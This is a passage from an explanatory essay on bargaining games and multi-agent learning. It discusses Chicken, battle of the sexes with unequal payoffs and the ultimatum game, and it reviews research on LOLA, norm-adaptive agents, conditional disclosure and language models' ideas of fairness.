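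The result shows that the agent less ready to adjust can get the larger share, but a convention that forms around the slower learner would have the same effect. A control with a slow naive learner would help to settle whether that happened here. Garcia Segura and colleagues' main comparisons match a shaper with a naive learner, so they give no crash rate for two shapers. They also warn that larger models, or models that can talk to each other, may behave differently.

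### A threat, or only a gradient?

Schelling's account holds up best on commitment. When one agent is unresponsive and the other adapts, the unresponsive one gets the larger share, whether its unresponsiveness comes from look-ahead, a low learning rate or a head start. When neither adapts, they may crash repeatedly, as LOQA and the level-2 agent did. All of these agents learned alongside their opponents. Agents that train separately and meet later have less chance to settle who yields.

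Brinkmanship in the stricter sense is mostly missing. The learners choose at random while they are uncertain, so they run risks, but none of the algorithms sets a level of risk for the opponent to consider. In most experiments, each agent ends up either almost always standing firm or almost always yielding.

Crashes also have different consequences in training. Hutter's owners receive only the payoff of the final round, so earlier crashes don't count against them. Even if every round counts, a patient agent can recover its losses. In the running example, an agent gets 4 less from a crash than from yielding, and an extra 2 from each later round in which the opponent yields, so 20 such rounds make up for ten crashes. But if a crash ended the relationship, the agent couldn't recover its losses and the opponent couldn't learn from the crash. Unlike the driver in Schelling's story, who yields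 because he foresees the collision, a naive learner yields because it has already been through several.

The versions of Chicken also differ in how well they represent a dispute over dividing a gain. In such a dispute, the pair earns the same total whether both yield or only one does. If a player stands firm more often than the rate in the table's last column, its opponent does better by yielding.

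| Game | T, R, S, P | Total if both yield | Total if one yields | Firmness above which yielding pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 6, 5, 4, 0 | 10 | 10 | 20% |
| Hutter | 40, 30, 0, −30 | 60 | 40 | 25% |
| Willi and colleagues | 1, 0, −1, −100 | 0 | 0 | 1% |
| Gallego and colleagues | 1, 0, −2, −4 | 0 | −1 | 33% |
| Garcia Segura and colleagues | 3, 2, 1, −5 | 4 | 4 | 14% |

In the games used by Hutter and by Gallego and colleagues, the total payoff is higher when both agents yield than when only one does, so an agent that stands firm takes more of the gain but also reduces the total. Agents can't ask for slightly less in any of the games, so the crash rates are weak evidence of how often learners would clash if they could choose from a full range of demands.

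The learners are better described as following a gradient than as representing a threat internally. LOLA's shaping term calculates how firmness affects the opponent, but its designers built in that calculation, and it contains no message of the form "yield or we both crash". The language-model shaper produces one letter at a time with no written reasoning, so the experiment offers no sign of a plan. The difference may not matter to the opponent, just as Schelling's truck driver has to back up if the other truck can't, whatever the other driver intended.

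An experiment could still test whether an agent stands firm to pressure its partner or out of habit. Suppose Garcia Segura and colleagues' shaper trained with a partner that went straight 30% of the time and never learned. Swerving would then earn an average of 1.7 per round and going straight only 0.6, so an agent that stood firm to change its partner's behavior should learn to swerve. If it stood firm only when the same partner could learn, its firmness would depend on its influence over the partner, as brinkmanship requires.

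## Battle of the sexes with unequal payoffs: agents trained apart under different ideas of fairness

Unlike most of the learners in those experiments, the agents in Stastny and colleagues' paper trained separately and met only afterwards. They played battle of the sexes with the payoffs changed so that the two players have different amounts at stake. The paper makes the strongest case for studying conflict over gains with a small game, because it uses only two moves per player to show how two companies can each train an agent to be fair and both end up with nothing.

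### Why a symmetric game is too easy

Both small games are bargaining problems as Stastny and colleagues define them, because the companies prefer different Pareto-optimal equilibria. But meeting this definition doesn't determine how hard it is to agree. In a symmetric game, any argument for 6:4 works equally well for 4:6, so flipping a fair coin is the obvious compromise.

Stastny and colleagues explain the coin's appeal using *welfare functions*, which are rules that rank outcomes for the pair. A welfare function is *impartial* if swapping the two players' payoffs never changes the ranking. The pair's total payoff, the product of their payoffs and the payoff of the worse-off player are all impartial. Stastny and colleagues argue that if the agents in a symmetric game have a fair coin, every impartial welfare function recommends using it.

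This is slightly too strong. The coin gives each company 5 on average, which maximises both the product of their payoffs and the payoff of the worse-off player. But the total is 10 whichever contract the companies sign, so a company that cares only about the total has no reason to insist on a coin. Two agents trained separately to maximise the total could settle on opposite contracts. Stastny and colleagues note that unmodified LOLA would fail to coordinate in the symmetric game too. Symmetry removes any principled reason for the owners to disagree, but their agents still have to learn to use the coin.

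### One table, three fair answers

Here is the version with unequal payoffs. The agents again have to name the same contract to get anything.

| | Agent 2 names the first contract | Agent 2 names the second contract |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 names the first contract | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Agent 1 names the second contract | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Agent 1 prefers the first contract and agent 2 prefers the second. The three welfare functions now give different answers.

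| Outcome | Payoffs | Total | Worse-off player | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first contract | 4, 1 | **5** | 1 | 4 |
| A fair coin decides | 3, 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | **4.5** |
| Always the second contract | 2, 2 | 4 | **2** | 4 |

Under the product rule, the coin is better than either contract alone and any other lottery between them. If the first contract comes up with probability p, the average payoffs are 2 + 2p and 2 − p. Their product, 4 + 2p − 2p², is highest when p is one half.

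Stastny and colleagues use the term *normative disagreement* for cases where agents have trained independently on inconsistent welfare functions. The term doesn't cover every selfish demand. In another of their examples, the two equilibria pay (15, 10) and (1, 11). Player 2 prefers the second, but it has a lower total, a lower payoff for the worse-off player, and a less equal split. No impartial rule would choose it, so player 2's owner would have no fairness argument for demanding it. In the game with payoffs of (4, 1) or (2, 2), each owner has a fairness argument for the equilibrium it prefers.

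The rules may differ less than their number suggests. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule also picks the fair coin in this game, since the coin gives each agent 75% of the most it could get. Steinerberger (2026) measured how far apart the solutions of different bargaining rules tend to be in *A Metric on Solutions of the Bargaining Problem*. The Nash, Raiffa and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules were close together, while the total-payoff rule had problematic cases. So a company that maximises the total payoff may be the hardest to reconcile with the others.

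The rules disagree here only because the table treats the two agents' payoffs as comparable. If we measure agent 1's payoffs in units twice as large, the contracts are worth 2 and 1 or 1 and 2, and the game is symmetric. The product and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules don't depend on the units, so they still choose the coin. The worse-off rule now chooses the coin too, and under the total rule both contracts and the coin are tied. If the payoffs are profits, money is a natural common unit. If they represent how much each company cares about the result, the companies may actually be disagreeing about how to compare one company's payoffs with the other's.

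The same change of units turns the game into one that researchers already use to test AI models. In Battle of the Colors, from the benchmark *VS-Bench* (2025), two players move around a small grid and get 2 and 1 if they meet on a red block, 1 and 2 if they meet on a blue one, and nothing if they choose different colours. The game tests whether models can coordinate despite conflicting preferences, but the same rule is fair for both sides.

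### What happens when the agents train apart

Stastny and colleagues compared four environments, which differ in whether agents are tempted to defect and whether fairness rules disagree.

| Environment | Social dilemma | Asymmetric bargaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma | yes | no |
| Coin Game | yes | no |
| Repeated battle of the sexes with unequal payoffs | no | yes |
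| Asymmetric bargaining Coin Game | yes | yes |

In the Coin Game, a red agent and a blue agent collect coins on a grid. An agent gets 1 for taking any coin and loses 2 when a coin of its own colour goes to the other agent. The bargaining version has two kinds of coin. The agents can take a Cooperation coin only by moving onto it together, and one of them benefits more from it than the other. Only the agent of the matching colour can take a Disagreement coin. Taking every Cooperation coin maximises the total payoff, while a rule that also accounts for equality sometimes lets the disadvantaged agent take a Disagreement coin.

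The study used two training methods. One was LOLA, which receives no fairness rule. The other was a version of approximate Markov tit-for-tat, an algorithm that Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich introduced in 2017. It learns a cooperative policy for both players that maximises a chosen welfare function, and a separate policy for punishing the other player. An agent using it cooperates until it detects a defection, then punishes for a while. Stastny and colleagues trained some of these agents to maximise the players' total reward and others to maximise that total minus a penalty for unequal rewards.

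Stastny and colleagues then tested the agents in *self-play*, with the partners they had trained with, and in *cross-play*, with partners from other training runs. Measuring success by a single welfare function would favour that function's idea of fairness. So they scored each pair under each welfare function, on a scale from 0 for the failure outcome to 1 for the best possible outcome, and kept the higher score. In the table with unequal payoffs, both contracts score 1 and a mismatch scores 0. If the welfare functions are the total payoff and the worse-off player's payoff, the coin scores 0.9.

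In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the original Coin Game, agents that trained apart typically cooperated. In the two bargaining games, their scores fell slightly when they had the same welfare function and sharply when they had different ones.

*Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, an earlier working draft by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues from March 2021, gives the payoffs in battle of the sexes, averaged over 40 training runs.

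| Pairing | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat, both maximise the total, trained together | 3.97 | 1.01 |
| Tit-for-tat, both maximise the total, trained apart | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| Tit-for-tat, both penalise inequality, trained together | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Tit-for-tat, both penalise inequality, trained apart | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Tit-for-tat, one of each, trained apart | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LOLA, trained together | 2.69 | 1.34 |
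| LOLA, trained apart | 1.30 | 0.70 |

The tit-for-tat results isolate the effect of the fairness rule. Agents trained separately lost at most 4% of their payoff when they had the same rule, but all of it when their rules differed.

The LOLA results are harder to interpret, but they look more like ordinary miscoordination than a dispute about fairness. Agents that trained together ended up always choosing the first contract, always choosing the second, or alternating between them. These outcomes match the three fair answers, but the agents had no fairness rule, and different runs of the same algorithm arrived at different conventions. When agents from different runs were paired, they lost about half of their payoffs. They did about as well as two agents playing the one-shot mixed equilibrium, who would average 1.33 and 0.67 and mismatch 56% of the time. That mismatch rate is close to the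 52% for the mixed equilibrium in the version with equal stakes.

LOLA's results in the bargaining Coin Game are even less informative about normative disagreement, because it mostly produced near-equal outcomes. Stastny and colleagues classified the runs that came slightly closer to the highest total as "utilitarian", but these were so similar to the other runs that pairing the two kinds caused little additional failure. The tit-for-tat agents in the same game differed much more clearly. The table gives their cross-play scores, including those of agents that accept either rule.

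| | Second agent: total | Second agent: penalises inequality | Second agent: accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent: total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| First agent: penalises inequality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| First agent: accepts either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Two agents with different rules scored 0.12 when the first maximised the total and the second penalised inequality, and 0.92 when the rules were swapped. This is probably because the Cooperation coin favours the first agent. In the low-scoring pairing, each agent has the rule that suits it. The second takes Disagreement coins as its fair share, and the first treats this as defection and punishes it. Stastny and colleagues did observe agents punishing behaviour that followed an impartial rule. When the rules are swapped, each agent's rule suits its partner, so neither takes anything the other would object to.

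In battle of the sexes, by contrast, agents with different rules got a payoff of 0 whichever agent had which rule. Even two agents that each try to favour the other name different contracts. The grid game does not have this peculiarity, and its results suggest that different ideas of fairness cause trouble mainly when each side thinks it is entitled to more than the other side's idea allows.

Stastny and colleagues also discarded some battle of the sexes runs, in which tit-for-tat agents that were supposed to maximise the total payoff learned the equal outcome instead. Removing them makes sense in an experiment about known differences in fairness rules. But a developer who judged agents only by how well they cooperated in self-play might not notice that training had produced the wrong rule, because two such agents would look perfectly cooperative.

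### Agents that accept more than one rule

Stastny and colleagues propose *norm-adaptive* agents, which can follow different norms depending on what has happened so far. In their definition, a norm includes a way to behave, a test for whether the other player has deviated, and a punishment for deviating. A norm-adaptive agent can therefore respond to an unexpected move by changing its norm instead of punishing.

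Their version of tit-for-tat receives a set of welfare functions and starts with one of them. If it detects that its partner is following a different welfare function, it picks again at random from its set. It punishes only behaviour it classifies as defection. In battle of the sexes, coordination failed only when the two agents' sets had no welfare function in common. In the grid game, the worst pairing improved from 0.12 to 0.69 when only the second agent accepted either welfare function, and to 0.91 when only the first agent or both agents did.

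Agents can agree quickly by switching rules at random. Suppose two agents start with different rules, notice each mismatch after one round, and then choose evenly between the two rules. Half of these choices match, so the agents lose two rounds on average before they agree, including the first. But each owner would like its agent to favour the rule the owner prefers. An agent that picks that rule 90% of the time agrees just as quickly with a partner that chooses evenly, and they settle on that rule in 90% of cases. If the two agents favour different rules this strongly, they lose between five and six rounds on average.

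### Flexibility can be exploited

The March 2021 draft shows the same problem more starkly. In it, Stastny and colleagues let the agents announce which rules they accept before they play. If the agents announce any of the same rules, they choose one of those at random. Otherwise, each follows its own default. Suppose each agent can either accept both the total rule and the inequality-averse rule or insist on one of them, which is the total rule for agent 1 and the inequality-averse rule for agent 2.

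| | Agent 2 insists | Agent 2 accepts either |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 insists | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| Agent 1 accepts either | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

Both agents' payoffs are ordered as in Chicken, with agent 1 getting 4, 3, 2 or 0 and agent 2 getting 2, 1.5, 1 or 0. Flexible agents have turned battle of the sexes into Chicken because two agents that both yield can now reach an agreement. At the mixed equilibrium, each agent insists a third of the time, so they fail to agree in 11% of cases instead of 56%, and both average payoffs double. But two flexible agents are not in equilibrium, since either owner would gain by replacing its agent with one that insists.

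In a distributional conflict, being willing to accept either option puts a player at a disadvantage whenever the other player is less flexible. This doesn't happen in a pure coordination game, because the players don't care which option they coordinate on.

More sophisticated designs can't remove this trade-off. Suppose agent 2 plays its part in an equilibrium that gives each agent 2. Agent 1 can't get more than 2 against it, because otherwise the outcome wouldn't be an equilibrium. By the same reasoning, agent 2 can't get more than 1 against an agent that plays its part in the equilibrium with payoffs of 4 and 1. So if each agent insists on its preferred equilibrium, they can get at most 2 and 1, whatever safeguards their designers add. Each would get the same amount by giving in to the other. Stastny and colleagues conclude that an agent can exceed this limit against agents with other fairness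 rules only if it stops playing its part in an equilibrium, which makes it exploitable.

Agents that insist on their favourite contract can do much worse than the limit. Agent 1's harshest punishment is to keep naming the first contract, which leaves agent 2 with at most 1. But agent 1 does the same thing when it insists on its favourite. Likewise, agent 2 both punishes and insists by naming the second contract. If each treats the other's insistence as a deviation and punishes it forever, both get 0 for the rest of the game.

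A simulation in *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) illustrates both sides of the trade-off. One type of player had no reason to change its move in battle of the sexes, even when it earned nothing. When two such players met, they stuck to their preferred options and got 0. Against every learning agent, such a player won its preferred outcome.

### What the game leaves out

Battle of the sexes has no temptation to defect, which helps isolate normative disagreement but also makes tolerance easier. In most negotiations, a greedy agent could present an excessive demand as a different idea of fairness. A norm-adaptive partner would have to tell the two apart, and the more rules it accepts, the more the greedy agent has to choose from. The bargaining Coin Game includes some of this temptation, and its tit-for-tat agents mistook fairness for defection.

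The agents also know each other's payoffs, which Stastny and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic because owners may not reveal their preferences honestly. If payoffs are private, two companies with the same welfare function, such as maximizing the total payoff, could still disagree about which contract is best. For example, if agent 2 convincingly claims that the second contract is worth slightly more than 3 to it, instead of 2, that contract appears to have the higher total.

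The payoff table doesn't include a move for making a commitment, although training an agent can serve as one. The March 2021 draft compares separately trained agents to Schelling's buyer, whose board has authorised him to pay at most $16,000. Each company trains its agent to follow a compromise between the two companies' interests, and the two compromises may be incompatible. But the companies choose without seeing each other's choices, so neither can gain by committing first.

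The fixed menu matters most if the payoffs are money. With the payoffs doubled, the first contract divides 10 as 8:2 and the second pays each company 4. If company 1 can sign the first contract and pay company 2 a fee of 3, both get 5, which is better for both than the second contract. This outcome has the highest total, the highest product and the best result for the worse-off company, so the three rules no longer conflict.

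The companies can instead have a different dispute about fairness. Suppose company 1 has another partner who would pay it 3. If company 1 thinks both sides should gain equally from the deal, it will ask for 6.5. If company 2 thinks both sides should end up with the same amount, it will ask for 5. Together they demand 11.5, more than the 10 available, so the deal fails. If the companies hold the opposite views, they ask for 5 and 3.5, and the deal succeeds. As in the grid game, the two sides fail to agree only if each holds the idea of fairness that favours it.

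A transfer also helps only if the agents think of using it. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, tested 2024 models on problems that involved dividing goods and some money fairly. In one problem, only one way of using the money made everyone equally well off without throwing anything away. People proposed it in 55% of answers, GPT-4o in 8% and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B never did.

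### Do language models have different ideas of fairness?

Hosseini and Khanna also provide some evidence that separately developed models disagree in the way the small game assumes. When they asked for the fairest option on a menu, GPT-4o chose the perfectly equal one in over 60% of answers to each of five problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in over 70% of answers to four of them. Gemini 1.5 Pro chose perfect equality less than 2% of the time and most often picked the option with the highest total. If these choices carried over to bargaining, a GPT-4o agent and a Gemini agent might insist on different contracts in the 4, 1 or 2, 2 game.

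That condition is doubtful, because the models were dividing things between other people and had nothing at stake. Their rules were also unstable, since the same models rarely proposed equal divisions when they had to work out an answer themselves instead of choosing from a menu. Some of the equal options were poor compromises. In one of Hosseini and Khanna's examples, the possible payoffs are 35 each, 45 and 65, or 80 and 40. The first is equal but worse for both people than the second, so a Pareto-optimal welfare function would never choose it.

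*Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026) comes closer to the original experiment by having agents with different guidance negotiate over scarce hospital resources. One agent receives an ethical framework, while its partner either receives no special guidance or is deliberately biased. This setup can test whether a principled agent influences an indifferent or prejudiced one, but it doesn't test normative disagreement, which requires two agents that each have a defensible principle.

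Agents might also agree too easily. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) examines language models that negotiate over shared resources for projects with different needs. The agents requested equal amounts in 12.5% of rounds, and almost half of those rounds had suboptimal outcomes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 requested equal amounts most often and GPT-5 Mini least often, but all three models compared sometimes did so. An equal split avoids a clash between fairness rules but loses any gains that depend on treating the two sides differently.

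Stastny and colleagues suggested training agents to deliberate together about which principle to use. In *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) tested something similar by repeating, with language-model agents, an experiment first run on groups of people. Each group had to agree unanimously on a principle for distributing income before its members knew which income class they would be in. In the main experiment, 29 of 33 AI groups chose to maximise average income while guaranteeing everyone a minimum, compared with 23 of 34 human groups.

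Groups using Chinese models split almost evenly between the guaranteed minimum (15 groups) and maximising the lowest income (14), while groups using American models favoured the guaranteed minimum by 21 to 4. Among groups that reached agreement, a randomly chosen Chinese-model group and American-model group would have different principles 53% of the time. But two Chinese-model groups would differ almost as often, 52% of the time, and two American-model groups 38% of the time. Much of the variation therefore comes from how a particular discussion goes, and buying models from the same country would not remove it.

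These discussions were also easier than bargaining between companies that know their positions. In the game with payoffs of 4, 1 or 2, 2, an agent that might end up on either side can expect 2.5 from the first contract and 2 from the second, so it has a selfish reason to support the higher total. An agent that knows it will be agent 2 no longer has that reason, because it would get 1 from the first contract and 2 from the second.

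Even if two agents agree on the most popular principle, maximising the average payoff subject to a guaranteed minimum, they could have the same dispute over what the minimum should be. A minimum of 1 selects the first contract, and a minimum of 2 selects the second. If the guarantee applies to average payoffs, a minimum of 1.5 selects the fair coin.

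## The ultimatum game: moving first and not knowing what the other will accept

In Stastny and colleagues' experiments, both agents choose at the same time and know what each contract is worth to the other. In the ultimatum game, one agent, the proposer, first offers a division of 10, and the other, the responder, then accepts or rejects it. They divide the 10 as proposed if the responder accepts, and otherwise both get nothing.

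### How much the first mover can take

A responder that cares only about its own payoff should accept any positive offer, since rejecting brings 0. A proposer that knows this offers the smallest amount it can. If the players can divide the 10 only into whole units, the proposer keeps at least 9. This is the *subgame-perfect* prediction, which requires each player's plan to be its best choice at every point in the game, including points the players never reach.

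If players can make empty threats, any division can be a Nash equilibrium, as Güth and Kocher (2013) explain in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*. Suppose the responder plans to reject anything below 5 and the proposer offers 5. Neither gains by changing its plan alone, so this is an equilibrium. But if the proposer offered 1 instead, the responder would do better to accept it, so its plan to reject is an empty threat.

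Moving first is also an advantage in Chicken, where agent 1 can stand firm and get 6, leaving agent 2 with 4. Battle of the Sexes ends the same way when the agents move in sequence. When the first mover can propose any split, it can take almost everything, because the second mover is no longer guaranteed 4. The division also depends on what company 2 could get elsewhere, as the table shows.

| Company 2's alternative | Chicken in sequence | Ultimatum game |
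|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6, 4 | almost 10, just over 0 |
| 3 | 6, 4 | almost 7, just over 3 |
| 4.5 | 4, 6 | almost 5.5, just over 4.5 |

In the ultimatum game, company 2 gets barely more than its alternative, and company 1 takes the rest. In Chicken, an alternative worth 3 makes no difference. With an alternative worth 4.5, agent 2 would rather crash than yield, so agent 1 has to yield and company 2 gets the larger share. Because Chicken allows only a fixed set of divisions, a change in bargaining position either has no effect or determines which company gets the larger share.

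The proposer gets so much because nobody can make another offer. The rules bind it to its proposal, much as the bet bound Schelling's house buyer. Suppose instead that the responder can reject the proposal and make one final counter-offer, but the gain shrinks from 10 to 9 before it does. The responder could then keep almost all of the 9, so the first proposer has to offer about 9 and keeps only about 1. If the gain shrinks to 1, the first proposer keeps about 9. Güth and Reinhard Tietz tested both versions on people in the 1980s, and Güth and Kocher report that the predicted 9:1 division never occurred.

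### What people offer and reject

Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982) ran the first experiment on the game, in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*. Falk summarises the results in the lecture slides *Experimental and behavioral economics*. Participants divided 4 or 10 German marks. The most common offer was half, made by 7 of 21 proposers, and the average offer was 37%. A week later, only 2 of 21 offered half, the average fell to 32%, and responders rejected 5 of the offers. Experience led proposers to offer less, but still far more than the predicted minimum.

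In *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments*, Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2004) combined 75 results from 37 papers and found that, on average, proposers offered 40% of the sum and responders rejected 16% of offers. Responders rejected less often when the sum was larger. According to Güth and Kocher, people almost always accept offers of 40–50%, but acceptance rates quickly approach zero for offers below 20%. A proposer who wants only money therefore does best by offering half or around 40%.

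Proposers' offers may therefore be selfish, but the rejections are harder to explain. Someone who cooperates in a Prisoner's Dilemma may care about the total payoff, but a responder who rejects an offer of 2 out of 10 reduces both the total and their own payoff.

Ideas of fairness also depend on how the players got their roles. When Güth and Tietz auctioned the roles, participants paid about twice as much to be the proposer as to be the responder. Equal splits almost disappeared, and responders got around a third of the money. When other researchers gave the role of proposer to people with better quiz scores, equal sharing also declined, and proposers showed a self-serving bias.

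### An alternative that the proposer cannot see

A proposer who faces such people doesn't know the smallest offer they will accept. The same problem arises between two selfish parties if one has an alternative that the other can't see.

Suppose company 2 has another potential partner. Company 1's agent knows only that this alternative is worth between 0 and 10, with every value equally likely. Company 1 has no alternative, and its agent makes one offer, y. Company 2's agent accepts if y is more than its alternative, which happens with probability y/10. Company 1's average payoff is therefore

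(10 − y) × y/10.

This is highest at y = 5, where it equals 2.5. The offer fails whenever the alternative is worth more than 5, which is half the time. The project is worth 10 and the alternative is worth less, so whenever the offer fails, both companies would have preferred some other division, even though neither agent made a mistake. Offering 8 would reduce the failure rate to 20%, but company 1 would then get only 1.6 on average.

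The deals that fail are the less valuable ones, because a deal creates less surplus when the alternative is good. The companies lose half the deals but only a quarter of the surplus.

If the alternative is worth between 0 and 5, the best offer is still 5, but company 2 now always accepts it. More generally, when every value in a range is equally likely, the best offer risks rejection only if the range is wider than the surplus that would remain if company 2 had the best alternative in the range.

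| Range of company 2's alternative | Width of range | Surplus with the best alternative | Best offer | Offers that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0% |
| 3 to 6 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 0% |
| 0 to 8 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 37.5% |
| 0 to 10 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 50% |
| 5 to 10 | 5 | 0 | 7.5 | 50% |

The same amount of uncertainty about the lowest offer the responder will accept can cause many failed offers or none. No offers fail if that minimum lies somewhere between 0 and 5, but half fail if it lies between 5 and 10.

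Company 2's agent can't solve this problem by announcing its alternative. If company 1 believed such announcements, an agent with an alternative of 1 could claim to have 9, so company 1 has no reason to believe them. Letting company 1 make a second offer may not help either. After a rejection, company 1 would want to offer 7.5, but if the agent loses nothing by waiting and expects that offer, it will reject 5 even if it has no alternative.

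In their standard form, Chicken and Battle of the Sexes cannot show this kind of failure, because each agent knows exactly what every outcome is worth to the other.

Adding a hidden alternative to Chicken doesn't reproduce the ultimatum game's results. Suppose agent 1 moves first, and agent 2's payoff in a crash is its alternative, worth between 0 and 5. If agent 1 stands firm, agent 2 yields 80% of the time. Agent 1 then averages 4.8 by standing firm and gets 4 by yielding, so it stands firm and they crash 20% of the time. If the alternative is worth between 0 and 10, agent 1 averages only 2.4 by standing firm, so it yields and they never crash.

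Chicken has crashes in the case where no ultimatum offers fail, and none in the case where half of them fail. This is because agent 1 can't make a binding offer of 5 in Chicken, and agent 2 can't walk away from 6 even if its alternative is worth 8.

### Whether a better procedure could prevent the failures

An ultimatum is a crude way to bargain. In the example above, the companies could avoid every failure by letting company 2's agent make the offer. That agent knows company 1 has no alternative, so it can demand almost all of the 10 and company 1 will accept.

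This solution doesn't work if both sides have private information. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983) that some worthwhile deals must then fail under certain conditions. Their theorem concerns a buyer and a seller of one item, each of whom knows only what the item is worth to them. The two values are independent, and each may fall anywhere within a range. The ranges overlap, so a trade may or may not be worthwhile. Both parties care only about their average gain in money. Under these conditions, no procedure can satisfy all of the following requirements:

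- The parties trade whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does, and only then.
- Neither party can gain by misreporting its value.
- Both parties are willing to take part once they know their own values.
- No outsider subsidises the trade.

In the running example, suppose each company's alternative is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 10, independently of the other's. The project is worthwhile if the alternatives add up to less than 10, which they do half the time. Under the best procedure that Myerson and Satterthwaite found for this case, the companies agree only if the alternatives add up to less than 7.5. They miss 44% of the worthwhile deals and 16% of the possible surplus. With an ultimatum, they would miss half of the worthwhile deals and a quarter of the possible surplus.

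The theorem doesn't imply that private information always causes failure. If neither alternative is worth more than 5, the project is always worthwhile, and both companies can accept an even split without revealing anything.

Fearon applied similar reasoning to states in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys lives and wealth, so there should be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. In the earlier example of a territory worth 10, the first country expects to get 5 from war and the second expects 3, so both prefer any settlement that gives the first country between 5 and 7. Fearon's argument assumes that each side has a true probability of winning, that neither side enjoys risk, and that they can divide what is in dispute finely enough to find such a settlement.

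Fearon argued that even then, rational governments can fight because they have private information or cannot commit to a deal. Private information causes war only if governments also have a reason to misrepresent it, since otherwise they could tell each other what they know.

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example of the information problem. Country 1 proposes a division of a territory, and country 2 either accepts or goes to war. Country 1 doesn't know whether country 2's army is weak or strong. Suppose the territory is worth 10, war costs each side 1, and country 2 wins with probability 0.4 if it is weak and 0.7 if it is strong. Fighting is then worth 3 to a weak country 2 and 6 to a strong one.

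Country 1 can offer 6 and be sure of keeping 4. If it offers 3 instead, it keeps 7 if country 2 is weak but faces a war worth 2 to it if country 2 is strong. The lower offer is better for country 1 on average if country 2 is less than 60% likely to be strong. But if country 1 makes that offer and country 2 is strong, country 2 rejects it and fights, although both would have preferred a settlement that gave 7 to country 2.

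### Proving an alternative instead of claiming it

These failures occur because neither side can prove what it knows. If company 2 could show company 1 its other partner's offer, the failures in the ultimatum example could disappear. An agent with an alternative of 8 would show it and get slightly more than 8. If every agent with an alternative above 5 does this, company 1 can infer that any agent that shows nothing has an alternative below 5. It then offers 5, and the agent accepts.

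Economists call this *unravelling*. DiGiovanni and Clifton note that under a range of conditions, parties who can prove their private information act as if they had revealed all of it. But company 1 gets almost all the benefit of the disclosure, since company 2 gets barely more than its alternative. If proving its alternative costs company 2 more than that small gain, it has no reason to do so, and half the deals fail again.

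In DiGiovanni and Clifton's war example, a country that proves its strength also exposes a weakness. Country 2 has a weak point in one of two places, and inspectors who assess its army would find out where. Country 1 would attack the weak point if it knew the location, but it wouldn't guess, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. A strong country 2 therefore refuses the inspection, and the countries go to war even though country 2 could have proved its strength.

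DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is *conditional disclosure*. Each side uses a device, such as a computer program, that reads the other side's device before revealing anything. Country 2 could admit inspectors only if country 1 had committed to an acceptable division and to not attacking the weak point. Otherwise, country 2 would reveal nothing and punish country 1.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that with such devices, an equilibrium can produce any feasible outcome that gives each player, whatever its private information, at least what it could secure on average while the others punished it and kept their own information secret. Some of these outcomes waste nothing. The result is consistent with Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, which applies when the parties can lie. The devices act on verified information, so the procedure doesn't have to make honesty profitable.

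In the running example, company 2's agent could reveal its alternative only to a proposer that had committed to sharing the surplus. Both companies do better on average than in the original ultimatum if company 2 gets between 25% and 50% of the surplus, but company 1 would prefer 25% and company 2 would prefer 50%. Disclosure prevents the failures caused by private information but doesn't settle this dispute, and DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that agents could still fail to agree on which outcome to aim for.

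Tennenholtz's programs rely on exact copies, so DiGiovanni and Clifton designed a program whose behavior depends on what the other program would do, not on whether its code is identical. With a small probability, it discloses its information and cooperates unconditionally. Otherwise, it discloses and cooperates only if the other program would do the same. The unconditional part stops two such programs from simulating each other forever, but it also makes them slightly exploitable. If the probability is 1% and no payoff is above 10, a player can gain at most about 0.2 on average by cheating.

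DiGiovanni and Clifton note that neither the AI systems nor the human institutions of the time had the transparency and commitment abilities that this approach needs. An agent must prove that the code it reveals controls its behaviour, and the code may itself contain private information. They suggest keeping an agent's strategy separate from its private data, or having copies of the agents inspect each other in a secure environment that deletes its contents if a copy tries to leak anything. But separately trained neural networks may not be able to interpret each other's commitments unless their developers coordinate. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) similarly objects that revealing source code may be impractical and that the agents' commitments may be incompatible.

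A company's alternative to a deal may be especially hard to verify by inspecting its agent. Inspection can reveal what the agent believes about the company's other offers, but the company may have given it false information. A signed offer from the other partner would be better evidence than the agent's source code.

### Agents that learn to propose and respond

Hutter analysed learning agents in an ultimatum game with two possible offers, 5:5 and 8:2. The responder always accepts an even split. The proposer learns how often to offer 5:5, and the responder learns how often to accept 8:2.

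A naive responder always becomes more willing to accept 8:2, because 2 is better than nothing. The proposer has a reason to become fairer only while the responder accepts 8:2 less than 62.5% of the time, so against a naive responder that reason eventually disappears.

A responder that anticipates the proposer's next step still learns to accept unfair offers, because accepting one gives it more than rejecting it, however fair the proposer is about to become. The same is true of responders that use SOS, which limits how strongly an agent tries to shape its opponent's learning. Only LOLA's full shaping term can make the responder less accepting, because it includes the benefit of pushing the proposer towards a 5:5 split.

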